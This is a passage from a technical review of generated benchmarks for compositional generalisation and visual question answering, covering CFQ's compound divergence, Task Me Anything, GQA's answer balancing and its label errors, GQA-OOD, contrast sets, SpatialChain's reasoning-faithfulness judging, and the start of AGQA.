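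Checking questions against Freebase removes those that no recorded fact could satisfy, but errors in the database still get through. Freebase lists 502 entities as both spouse and parent of the same person, so one CFQ question asks whether Wallace Stevens influenced "Levi Seeley's spouse and parent".

The generator produced far more questions than CFQ needed. Keysers and colleagues then selected questions that covered as many different combinations of rules as possible and were spread evenly from simple to complicated.

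### Atoms, compounds and divergence

An atom in CFQ is a single rule, and a compound is a combination of rules that the generator applied together. Because the generator records every rule it uses, it can list the atoms and compounds of each question. A good test of recombination has similar atoms in the training and test sets but different compounds, so that if a model fails, unfamiliar atoms are not the reason.

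To measure the difference between the two sets, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient:

C<sub>α</sub>(P, Q) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup> × q<sub>k</sub><sup>1−α</sup>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of item k in the training set and q<sub>k</sub> its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a divergence:

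atom divergence = 1 − C<sub>0.5</sub>(atoms in training, atoms in test)

compound divergence = 1 − C<sub>0.1</sub>(compounds in training, compounds in test)

Suppose there are only two question forms, "Who ...?" and "Did ...?", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". These four atoms form four compounds. The table compares one test set with three possible training sets:

| | Who directed? | Who produced? | Did ... direct? | Did ... produce? | Compound divergence |
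|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | |
| Training: same mix | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Training: reversed mix | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.07 |
| Training: two compounds missing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.77 |

In every row, half of the questions begin with "Who" and half use "direct", so the atom divergence is always 0. When two compounds are missing, their terms in the sum are 0 and the other two terms add up to 2 × 0.5<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.1<sup>0.9</sup> = 0.235, so the compound divergence is 1 − 0.235 = 0.765.

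Reversing the mix hardly changes the result, because Keysers and colleagues set the exponent on the training share to just 0.1 so that a compound's presence in training would matter much more than its frequency. With an exponent of 0.5, the last two divergences would be 0.20 and 0.55.

Real compounds overlap because every large one contains smaller ones. To avoid counting the same difference repeatedly, the calculation gives a compound less weight if it usually occurs inside the same larger compound. For example, a compound that does so 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.4.

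An algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds one question at a time, choosing whichever keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an earlier question to avoid getting stuck with a poor split. It also makes some random choices, so it can produce several splits from the same data. A maximum-divergence split has the highest compound divergence the algorithm can find with an atom divergence of at most 0.02. The three published splits have compound divergences of 0.69 to 0.71, and each has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions.

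CLEVR's colour swap and the CLOSURE test each withhold a few hand-picked combinations. A maximum-divergence split instead spreads the difference between the training and test sets across all the compounds used to calculate the divergence, and random samples from the two sets look much alike to a reader.

### What random splits hide

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network, none of which had seen other text beforehand:

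| Accuracy (%) | Random split | Maximum-divergence splits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 |

The high scores on the random split are weak evidence of recombination, because most of the test questions resemble training questions. When names and verbs are replaced by placeholders, 71% of the question patterns in the random test set also occur in training, compared with 1% to 3% in the maximum-divergence splits. All three networks stayed above 95% on the random split even with a tenth of the training data. More data of the same kind would probably not have solved the maximum-divergence splits, since accuracy had nearly levelled off at about 80,000 training questions.

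For the question about the male film director, the training set has 1,432 questions of the same form with two joined verbs ("edit and direct") and 909 with two joined objects ("M0 and M1"), but none with both. All three networks got the question wrong in every run. In the example Keysers and colleagues print, the query requires the director to have directed both films and edited M0, but omits the condition that he edited M1. Leaving out a condition was the most common kind of error.

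Length is another possible explanation, because the test questions in these splits are somewhat longer than the training questions, and their queries longer still. To check this, Keysers and colleagues compared many splits with different divergences. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for 11% to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up on the effect of training-set size, accuracy also fell as compound divergence rose for networks designed to recombine what they had learned.

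### How later language models did

Scores rose quickly once researchers used models pretrained on large amounts of text. The table combines results collected or produced in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) with results from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026). All are averages over the three maximum-divergence splits.

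| Model and method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 34.6 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 49.5 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned on reformulated queries | 83.9 |
| LeAR, a specialised architecture | 90.9 |
| Codex, prompted step by step | 95.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 78.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning added | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning added | 83.9 |

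Reformulating the queries, without changing the questions, raised T5-3B's score by 34 points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the output format. Compound divergence does not separate this from the difficulty of recombining familiar parts.

Drozdov and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, to translate CFQ questions into queries without training it on CFQ. They prompted it to break each question into parts, then chose 4 to 35 worked examples that together covered those parts. The examples came from a pool of 1,000 training questions, about 1% of the total. Codex translated simpler versions of the question first and used those translations to build the full query. On a sample of 500 questions, this method scored 94.4%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary worked examples without the breakdown.

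Fu and Liu's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its finished query instead of for matching the recorded query word by word, added two to three points. Both of their models are small for 2026, so these scores show what routine training can achieve and are not an upper limit.

For pretrained models, it's unclear whether the compounds in the test are new. Compound divergence compares the test questions only with CFQ's own training questions, but Codex had also learned from a huge amount of other material. Drozdov and colleagues thought Codex was unlikely to have memorised the test, because simple prompting worked less well and the step-by-step method also required translating new, simpler questions. That is a reasonable argument against memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the combinations of words and grammar were new to the model.

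Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, point out that this problem affects large language models generally, because their training data is mostly unknown. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) avoids a split by asking a model to write a program that describes the rules behind a data set. It then uses those rules to estimate how well the model understands how the parts combine.

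### When compound divergence misleads

A higher compound divergence does not always mean a harder test. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) showed this with SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In one experiment, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, while the test used it in longer commands. Adding as many as 90 invented verbs to the training data raised accuracy from 3% or less to as much as 93%. Compound divergence also rose, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.94.

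The formula explains why. Suppose training and test start with the same mix of compounds, and nine-tenths of the training data are then replaced by constructions that never occur in the test. Each test compound's share of the training data falls to a tenth of what it was, so the Chernoff coefficient falls from 1 to 0.1<sup>0.1</sup> = 0.79 and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.21. But the test is no harder, and the extra variety may help the model learn the general rule. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure. Their changes also raised atom divergence, which CFQ's splits keep very low, so the result does not refute the pattern found in CFQ. But it does mean that compound divergence shouldn't be used to compare the difficulty of two benchmarks.

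A new combination may also have the same effect as one already in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers on sequences of text operations, such as sorting the letters of a string and keeping only the vowels. Some different sequences always produce the same result. Models trained only on final results seemed to handle new sequences well, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero when no test sequence had the same overall effect as a training sequence.

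CFQ contains such equivalents too. With names replaced by placeholders, its 239,357 questions have 123,262 different queries, so each query belongs to almost two questions on average. This may help a model on a random split, where 73% of the general query patterns in the test set also occur in training, but it can't help much on the maximum-divergence splits, where 2% to 8% do.

### Task Me Anything: questions on request

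Even a well-chosen fixed list may not contain the questions a particular user cares about. Someone who needs a model to recognise the shapes of rotating objects learns little from average scores on thousands of other questions. *Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides a generator that builds a test around what the user wants to know.

Task Me Anything uses scene graphs for 113,018 photographs and 9,848 videos, taken from GQA and AGQA, two benchmarks discussed below. It also uses 1,996 three-dimensional models of objects, which people labelled by colour, material, shape and the angles from which they are recognisable. Altogether the labels name 365 kinds of object, 655 attributes and 335 relations. The 28 task generators, each a short program with its own templates, use these labels to write multiple-choice questions.

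Some generators use the existing photographs and videos. Others compose new pictures, either by placing images of objects in a grid or by rendering objects on a table with Blender, the software used for CLEVR. A task plan specifies what matters for the question, such as two apples in certain positions. The program can make many pictures from one plan by changing the background and the other objects. Zhang and colleagues call everything made from one plan a task, and list how many tasks are possible:

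| Material | Possible tasks |
|---|---|
| Grids of object images | 223.8 million |
| Rendered tabletop images | 454.2 million |
| Rendered tabletop videos | 114.2 million |
| Photographs | 68,964 |
| Real videos | 1.2 million |

The total is about 793 million, which the paper gives as "over 750 million". Nearly all of it comes from pairing objects. In the grid images, for example, questions that relate one object to another, such as "Where is the vacuum cleaner with respect to the backpack?", make up 99.9% of the tasks. Counting questions contribute only 33,657. The total therefore reflects the number of possible object pairs more than the variety of skills tested.

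Less than 0.2% of the tasks use photographs or real videos, because a generator that uses existing material can only produce questions about what that material shows. Results on composed images are a useful but imperfect guide to results on photographs. When Zhang and colleagues ranked 18 models, the correlation between the ranking on photographs and the ranking on composed images was 0.85 for grids and 0.79 for tabletop scenes.

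### Finding weak points with a limited budget

There are 793 million tasks, too many to run a model on, so the system estimates most of the results. A user can ask for the tasks on which a model does best or worst, scores above or below a threshold, beats another model by a given margin, or does unusually badly compared with its own average. The user also sets a budget, the number of tasks the system may run.

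Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using this budget. Random runs the model on randomly chosen tasks and answers the user's question from those results alone. Fitting also starts with random tasks, but then trains a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to predict accuracy on the rest from a text description of each task. Active works in rounds, updating its predictions after each one and using them to choose the next tasks. If the user wants to find the tasks on which the model does worst, it tests those with the lowest predicted accuracy. If the user asks about an accuracy threshold, it tests those predicted to be closest to it.

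To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues ran 13 open models on more than 100,000 tasks, with 15 questions per task, and treated the results as the truth. They then posed 1,137 queries, each with a budget of 2,000 tasks. In the table, the first column of results gives the share of the true best or worst tasks, or labels, that a method found. The other columns give the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's reports that were correct with the share of relevant cases it found.

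| Method | Best or worst found (%) | Threshold, F1 (%) | Comparing two models, F1 (%) | Unusual results, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.3 | 44.1 | 37.3 | 35.0 |
| Fitting | 46.8 | 46.5 | 52.6 | 43.9 |
| Active | 70.6 | 46.6 | 61.9 | 56.4 |

Active was clearly the best method except on threshold queries, where it did little better than random sampling. In comparisons of two models, 90% of the differences Active reported were real, but it found only 55% of those that existed. Random sampling found 25% and reported no false differences.

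The test was easier than real use because the budget covered a much larger share of the possible tasks. Each generator's pool held between 2,464 and 17,238 tasks, so a budget of 2,000 covered between about 12% and 81% of a pool. The full generator for questions about where one object is relative to another has more than 61 million tasks, and the same budget covers about 0.003% of them.

The "truth" was also noisy, because each task was scored on only 15 questions. If a model had the same 30% chance of answering every question correctly, it would still get all 15 wrong on about 82 of the 17,238 tasks, and any list of its ten worst tasks would be down to chance. This noise may help explain one of the weakest results. When Zhang and colleagues searched for the counting tasks that best fitted a query about one model, Active found 20% of the true top tasks whether the budget was 1,000, 2,000 or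 3,000. However, the average true rank of the tasks it returned improved from 44 to 21 as the budget grew.

A separate test gives better evidence that the method finds real weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues used Active to collect tasks on which open models did badly, then made a benchmark of 15,837 questions from them. GPT-4o, which was not used in the selection, also scored clearly lower on these questions than on random ones. If the open models had done badly only by chance, the questions would not have been harder for GPT-4o.

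A model's apparent weak point may still come from the wording of the prompt. On the grid images in this benchmark, GPT-4o scored 40.9% with a short prompt and 31.5% with a more detailed one. InstructBLIP-7B, a smaller open model, scored 1.1% with the short prompt and 22.9% with the detailed one, so its score with the short prompt can't have been a measure of its vision.

### Answers and conditions that coverage leaves out

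Neither compound divergence nor the number of possible tasks measures the balance of answers. In the example with four compounds, suppose every "Did ... direct?" question has the answer "yes" and every "Did ... produce?" question has the answer "no". The divergences stay the same because their formulas do not include answers, but a model could answer all these questions from the verb alone.

CFQ prevents this in a separate step by choosing at random between the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. It has 65,092 questions with the answer "yes" and 65,479 with "no". The balance matters only to those who use CFQ's answers, since the usual task is to write the query. A model that knows a lot about films could still answer some of the questions without consulting Freebase.

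In Task Me Anything, a composed scene can have the apple in any position, so the generator could make each position the answer equally often. But the number of possible tasks doesn't show whether it does. If 40% of the objects in a catalogue were white and the program drew objects at random, "white" would be the answer to about 40% of the colour questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a generator's rules can favour certain objects or scenes.

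Like t-way coverage, both measures apply only to what someone recorded. CFQ's compounds, for example, do not include the filters that remove unnatural questions. In Task Me Anything, the plan for a counting task lists objects, numbers and positions but not the background. Suppose a model often miscounts apples against a dark background. Its errors would be spread over all the counting tasks, and because Fitting and Active predict accuracy from the task's description, neither could identify the background as the cause. Zhang and colleagues note that scene graphs could be extended to include lighting and shadows, which would let users ask about such conditions.

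## GQA: questions from human annotations of photographs

CLEVR's generator had a complete list of objects before it drew a picture, but no such list exists for a photograph. Hudson and Manning (2019) generated the questions in *GQA* from human annotations of 113,018 photographs in Visual Genome, a public collection in which people had marked objects, attributes and relations and described them in their own words. People overlook things and make mistakes, so some of the computed answers are wrong. Some answers are also predictable. Most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden, so a model can often guess correctly without using the photograph.

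### From free text to usable labels

Because the annotators used their own words, the same thing could appear under several names. Hudson and Manning corrected typos, merged synonyms and dropped rare or vague concepts. They sorted the remaining words into categories such as animals, fruits, colours and materials, first by comparing word vectors and then by hand. The cleaned scene graphs use 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. Hudson and Manning also removed relations that would produce odd questions, such as a hand "hugging" a bear.

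GQA also includes labels that the annotators did not supply. The boxes drawn around objects show which object is to the left of another, and the attributes show which objects share a colour, material or shape. Some scenes also have a label for the location or the weather, if the objects in them made it clear.

Missing labels are harder to repair. The answer "no" to "Is there a bag?" is correct only if the photograph contains no bag, and the phrase "the bag" requires exactly one. But a Visual Genome annotator may have skipped a bag. Hudson and Manning ran object detectors with a low threshold, so that even a doubtful match counted as a possible bag. The generator treats an object as absent only if the detectors find no match, and as unique only if they find no second one. This reduces errors, but the detectors can miss the same bag the annotator missed.

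### Nested references and plausible wrong alternatives

The generator has 524 patterns in 117 groups, which correspond to question families. Each group has a functional program, as in CLEVR, and a set of wordings. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 patterns by hand and derived the other 274 from questions people wrote for VQA 1.0, an older benchmark, by replacing specific words with slots.

A slot for an object can hold a description, which can contain another description. "The apple" can become "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator", and an animal can become "the animal that is wearing the red coat in front of the window". The generator uses a plain name if the detectors confirm that the object is unique, and otherwise uses a longer description. This nesting lets a few hundred patterns produce questions with several steps. Hudson and Manning count 52% of GQA's questions as combining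 steps in this way, compared with 3% in VQA v2.

Questions with the answer "no", and questions that offer a choice, need a wrong alternative. If a girl is eating cake, the generator might ask whether she is eating ice cream. It picks alternatives that often occur with the subject and fit the other objects in the scene, so a model can't reject them as absurd. It excludes alternatives too close to the truth, such as orange for something pink. But if there is no ice cream in the photograph, a model can still answer correctly by checking for ice cream, without working out what the girl is eating.

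Further rules exclude questions that give away their own answer ("What colour is the red apple?") or have more than one answer. For example, the generator leaves out questions about what is on a table, because there is usually more than one thing. It produced 22,669,678 questions, or about 200 per photograph.

### Smoothing the answers

Hudson and Manning used the functional programs to group the questions in two ways. The broad groups depend only on the type of answer, such as colour, while the narrow groups also depend on the subject, such as apples. They smoothed the distribution of answers in the broad groups first and then in the narrow ones. Smoothing only the broad groups would not be enough, because a model could still guess the answer from the noun, as in the example of plates and shoes.

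Within a group, the procedure goes through the answers from most to least frequent. At each step it compares the answers reached so far, called the head, with the remaining ones, called the tail. If the ratio of head questions to tail questions exceeds a chosen limit, it discards head questions by rejection sampling. It also keeps the ratio between each answer and the next most frequent one within set limits, so that the answers keep their order of frequency. Removing questions with common answers raises the share of rare answers without adding any.

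Suppose a group contains 1,000 questions about the colour of apples, with 800 answers "red", 140 "green" and 60 "yellow". Let the head be at most three times as large as the tail, and let each answer have between 50% and 80% as many questions as the one ranked above it. These numbers are invented, and the following is one way to satisfy all the limits:

| | Red | Green | Yellow | Total | Best blind score |
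|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 140 | 60 | 1,000 | 80% |
| After step 1 | 280 | 140 | 60 | 480 | 58% |
| After step 2 | 105 | 75 | 60 | 240 | 44% |

In step 1, the head contains only red. The other 200 answers would allow 600 red ones, but green must be at least half as frequent as red, so only 280 red questions stay. In step 2, red and green together may have at most 3 × 60 = 180 questions. Shrinking both in proportion would leave 120 red and 60 green questions, making green as frequent as yellow, so 105 red and 75 green questions stay instead.

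In this example, the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rises by 72%, from 0.90 to 1.55 bits. Hudson and Manning report the same percentage increase for GQA. Guessing the most common answer can still be useful after such a large rise, since a model that always answers "red" would be right 44% of the time, compared with 33% if the three answers were equally common.

Hudson and Manning then removed questions that were too similar to others and adjusted the mix of question types. These steps and the smoothing reduced the data from 22.7 million questions to 1.7 million.

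### Blind scores, and why the real-world pattern stayed

The table shows some of the results in the GQA paper. Open questions can have any answer, while two-way questions have a yes-or-no answer or offer two options. The existence column covers questions such as whether the photograph contains an apple. MAC is the network also used in the CLOSURE tests.

| Accuracy (%) | Open | Two-way | Existence | All |
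|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer in the narrow group, blind | 17.0 | 47.5 | 54.0 | 31.3 |
| Question-only network, blind | 22.7 | 61.9 | 74.3 | 41.1 |
| Bottom-Up attention network, sees picture | 34.8 | 66.6 | 78.5 | 49.7 |
| MAC, sees picture | 38.9 | 71.2 | 81.5 | 54.1 |
| Humans | 87.4 | 91.2 | 88.1 | 89.3 |

MAC, the best model at the time, scored just 13 points higher than a network given only the question, and 7 points higher on existence questions. The first two rows suggest that the wording of a question still helped predict its answer. Guessing the most frequent answer for each type and subject gets 54% of existence questions right, so balancing worked within the groups, but the question-only network reached 74% by using the rest of the wording. GQA's groups are too coarse to remove these regularities, and AGQA, a later benchmark of questions about videos, uses stricter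 ones.

Hudson and Manning cite blind scores of 67% on binary questions and 27% on open questions for VQA v2, which pairs similar pictures that have different answers to the same question. GQA's blind scores are only slightly lower, at 62% and 23%.

*Cambrian-1* (2024), a study of models that combine images and text, also found that these models scored nearly 40 points above random guessing on GQA without seeing the images, and attributed this to a strong language bias. Some of that gap is harmless, because random guessing does badly on open questions, which have many possible answers. A model that can't see the image gains a lot just by naming a colour when asked for one.

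Hudson and Manning deliberately kept the most common answers the most common. The alternative they had in mind was to give the training and test sets opposite tendencies, so that common answers in one are rare in the other. They argue that this may unfairly penalize models for learning something true about the data, since people and machines can reasonably make an educated guess when they lack other information. They also wanted the questions to stay true to life. Their position is reasonable for a model meant for ordinary photographs, where knowing that apples are usually red helps it interpret a blurred one.

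Training and test questions come from the same distribution, so the most common answer in a group of training questions is usually the best guess for that group in the test too. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a model that used the image to identify an apple as red from one that guessed red because it was the most common answer in training.

### Consistency

Hudson and Manning proposed several measures besides accuracy. The most useful is consistency, which relies on the fact that one answer can settle other questions. If there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then the plate is to the right of the apple, and there is a red fruit to the left of the plate. The functional programs make it possible to find these entailed questions automatically.

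consistency = average, over all questions the model answered correctly, of its accuracy on the questions they entail

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly. The first entails four others, of which it gets three right, and the second entails two, of which it gets one right. Its consistency is the average of these, (75% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 62.5%. People scored 98.4% and MAC 81.6%, so on average MAC failed almost one in five of the questions entailed by one it had answered correctly.

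Hudson and Manning consider consistency more robust against guessing than accuracy, and it may be, but the question-only network still reached 68.7%, presumably because many entailed questions need only a "yes" or "no". Their plausibility measure checks whether an answer occurs with the question's subject anywhere in the data. The question-only network scored higher on it than MAC did (87.3% against 84.5%), so a high plausibility score is weak evidence that a model uses the image.

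### Missing and wrong labels

Besides producing a false "no", an object missing from the annotations can make a description seem unique when it fits two things in the photograph. A wrong attribute affects every question that uses it. Nested questions are especially vulnerable to annotation errors because they rely on several labels. If each label were correct 98% of the time and errors were independent, all the labels behind a five-label question would be correct only about 90% of the time.

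Two manual reviews give similar error rates. Roger, Humane and colleagues (2025), in *CHIRP*, found wrong answers in 9 of 100 randomly chosen GQA questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 14.6%. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, reviewed 600 questions from the balanced data and sorted the faults by kind:

| Fault | Share of questions (%) | Example |
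|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 6.7 | A white door and a green logo recorded as the same colour |
| Object not clearly visible | 4.3 | A question about a marker that isn't in the picture |
| Ambiguous object | 5.8 | "The person in front of the cabinets" when there are two |
| Several correct answers | 7.0 | "Road" recorded, "street" also correct |
| Synonym or broader term | 9.1 | "Batter" recorded, "batsman" also correct |
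| Singular or plural | 1.0 | "Women" recorded for one woman |

The first three rows involve problems with the labels or the question, while the other three come from accepting only one answer. When Luo and colleagues gave credit for close alternatives, the score of LXMERT, a network pretrained on about nine million image-text pairs, rose from 60.1% to 64.6%.

If 9% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 91%, which is close to the human score of 89.3%. Roger and colleagues conclude that two models within three points of each other on GQA could be equally good. This is possible, but the error rate alone doesn't show it, because both models are scored against the same wrong answers. Random errors would mostly shrink the difference between their scores. The ranking is more likely to be wrong if one model has learned the annotators' habits and reproduces their mistakes.

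There is some evidence that models do this. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) had people grade the answers of models trained and tested on GQA. The graders gave lower scores than the automatic comparison with the recorded answers. Some responses that most graders rejected had passed the automatic comparison because they matched a recorded answer that was wrong.

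### Rare answers

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, measured the drawback of keeping the real-world pattern. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, uses GQA's balanced training set unchanged but scores common and rare answers separately. To find groups where some answers are much more common than others, they divided the entropy of each narrow group by the highest entropy possible for its number of answers. A result of 1 means all answers are equally common, and they kept groups below 0.9. In these groups, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer.

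The finished apple group in the example above has a normalised entropy of 0.98, so GQA-OOD would leave it out. After step 1, its entropy is only 0.85, which is low enough to include. The average answer then has 160 questions and the limit for a rare answer is 192, so green and yellow are rare and red is common. In the real data, 51,045 of the 132,062 validation questions (39%) belong to groups with entropy below 0.9, even though GQA's balancing had already smoothed them. Some of this imbalance is probably due to chance, since these groups have only 13 questions on average.

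| Accuracy (%) | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only network, blind | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Bottom-Up attention network | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| MMN | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

Every model did worse on questions with rare answers, and the gap grew when Kervadec and colleagues tightened the definition of "rare". For the rarest answers, accuracy was about 30 points below the overall score. LXMERT gave a common answer to 25% of the questions whose true answer was rare under the standard definition, and to 42% under a much stricter one.

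GQA's smoothing helped mostly on rare answers, so overall accuracy shows little of the benefit. Kervadec and colleagues trained the Bottom-Up network once on the balanced questions and once on equally large samples of the unbalanced ones. Overall accuracy was 60.7% after training on the balanced questions and 59.8% after training on the unbalanced ones. On the rarest answers they tested, the figures were 24.6% and 18.3%.

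They also trained a model that received the labelled objects instead of the picture. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was, which suggests that models default to common answers mainly when they don't recognise the contents of the picture well enough. But this model had another advantage, because its input was the same labels that produced the answers, including the incorrect labels.

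Labels are probably wrong more often when the answer is rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 apples are red and 100 are green, and annotators confuse the colours 5% of the time. They then label 140 apples green, of which 45 (32%) are really red. Of the 860 apples labelled red, only 5 (0.6%) are really green. A model that identified every colour correctly would therefore be marked wrong far more often when the labelled answer is green. These errors may explain some of the gap in GQA-OOD, though a model that guesses the common answer would show the same pattern.

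Three training methods designed to stop models from relying on answer frequencies all lowered accuracy on rare answers, from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%. One of them had raised the same network's score from 40.1% to 52.0% on VQA-CP2, a benchmark whose training and test sets have different answer distributions. This partly supports Hudson and Manning's doubts about such splits, since a method can raise a model's score on them without making it better at recognising unusual things.

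### Changing the question so that its answer changes

A model that has learned which answers go with which questions should fail when a small change to the question reverses the answer. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) automated such changes in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*. Given the question "Is there a fence near the puddle?", with the answer "yes", their program finds an object that is not in the scene graph, such as a wall, replaces "fence" with "wall" and records the answer "no". It can also replace "left" with "right" in a question about whether the puddle is to the left of the zebra. The program generated 28,968 changed questions from 11,263 validation questions that fit six templates.

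| Question and what changes | MAC, original (%) | MAC, changed (%) | LXMERT, original (%) | LXMERT, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the picture, new object | 68 | 57 | 94 | 81 |
| Colour, new object | 49 | 49 | 69 | 62 |
| "Are there X near the Y?", new object | 85 | 66 | 98 | 79 |
| "Do you see X or Y?", new object | 88 | 53 | 95 | 65 |
| "Is the X left of the Y?", new object | 85 | 44 | 96 | 69 |
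| "Is the X left of the Y?", new relation | 71 | 38 | 93 | 55 |
| All | 65 | 52 | 84 | 67 |

On the last template, a model that ignored the relation would give the same answer to both versions and get exactly one right, so its two scores would add up to 100%. MAC's scores add up to 109%, which means swapping left and right barely changed its answers. LXMERT's add up to 148%, so it used the relation in many cases but far from all.

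Label errors explain little of the overall drop. Crowdworkers correctly answered 76.6% of a sample of original questions and 72.3% of the changed ones. Bitton and colleagues attribute most of that difference to faulty scene graphs. In one photograph, a couch was unlabeled, so the program recorded "no" as the answer to a question about a brown chair or couch. Both human scores are well below the 89.3% in the GQA paper, perhaps because these templates produce more ambiguous questions.

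When Bitton and colleagues added about 80,000 changed questions to the training data, MAC's score on the changed test questions rose from 51.5% to 68.4% and LXMERT's from 67.2% to 77.2%. Accuracy on the original questions fell by about one point or less. The models may have really improved, but the same program changed both the training and test questions, so they could also have learned patterns in how that program changes questions. For example, a model could answer a question about a wall that isn't in the picture without understanding "near".

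### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare that reasoning with the labels too. For *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) selected GQA questions about spatial relations, such as whether there are kittens to the right of a piece of bread that is to the right of a knife. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the scene graph and had it write a reference explanation for each question. They kept only the explanations that ended in GQA's recorded answer, which left 28,350 training examples and 899 test examples.

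Sousa and colleagues tested seven models, and tested two of these again after fine-tuning them on the training examples. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each model's reasoning with the scene graph and scored the reasoning's faithfulness from 0 to 1. They defined the shortcut rate as the share of correct answers whose reasoning scored 0.5 or less. They repeated the grading with GPT-5.6 as the judge.

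| Model | Accuracy (%) | When answer is "yes" (%) | When answer is "no" (%) | Shortcut rate, Claude judge (%) | Shortcut rate, GPT judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 85.0 | 92.8 | 71.7 | 22 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 82.2 | 91.3 | 66.6 | 19 | 40 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 45 | 60 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 87.3 | 71.1 | 58 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 87.6 | 66.6 | 39 | 55 |
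| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 47 | 65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 26 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 26 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 25 | 37 |

Models with the same accuracy differ widely in how well their reasoning fits the labels. GLM-4.1-9B and InternVL3.5-4B both scored 81.3%, but both judges found weak reasoning more often in InternVL3.5-4B. The measured rate of weak reasoning depends heavily on the judge. For the original Qwen3-VL-8B, it is 26% with one judge and 59% with the other. However, the two judges rank the nine systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

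The term "shortcut rate" also overstates what the judges measure. Their instructions define a score of 0.5 as mostly grounded, with weak or missing support in some step. When Sousa and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.4, the rate fell below 3% for seven of the nine systems. Most of the supposed shortcuts are therefore incomplete explanations, such as those that only restate the question as a fact. A model can look at the right objects and still explain its answer badly. InternVL3.5-4B is a clearer case of shortcut answers, because the reasoning for 30% of its correct answers still scored below 0.4.

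Selecting questions from a balanced set can make the answers unbalanced again, and here 63% of the yes/no test questions have the answer "yes". Fine-tuning on similarly skewed data made both Qwen models better at "yes" questions and worse at "no" questions. If "yes" and "no" questions had equal weight, the larger model's accuracy gain would shrink from 6.2 points to 4.0. The smaller model's would shrink from 3.8 to 0.3, so nearly all of its apparent improvement comes from answering "yes" more often.

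Sousa and colleagues had six people grade a sample of 198 explanations, with two people grading each one. The judge's grades matched individual people's about as well as people's grades matched each other's, though neither correlation was strong (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.44). The people looked at the photograph, but the judge had only the scene graph, so if an annotator missed an object, a model that describes it correctly can lose points for making it up.

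## AGQA and AGQA 2.0: video questions balanced twice

In GQA, a network given only the question answered 74% of the existence questions correctly, because questions were grouped for balancing without regard to most of their wording. AGQA (Action Genome Question Answering) applies a similar method to videos, where questions can also be about the order and length of actions. Its first version had the same weakness. AGQA 2.0, released a year later, uses finer groups for balancing.

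### From labelled videos to 192 million questions

*AGQA* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2021) generates questions about 9,600 videos, each about 30 seconds long, that crowdworkers filmed in their homes. The labels come from two existing collections. Charades records when each action, such as opening a refrigerator, starts and ends. Action Genome labels five frames from each action with the visible objects and the person's relationship to them, such as holding a dish or sitting on a chair. On average, 35 of a video's roughly 900 frames have labels, according to *GHR-VQA* (Brilli, Pitsikalis and Maragos, 2025).

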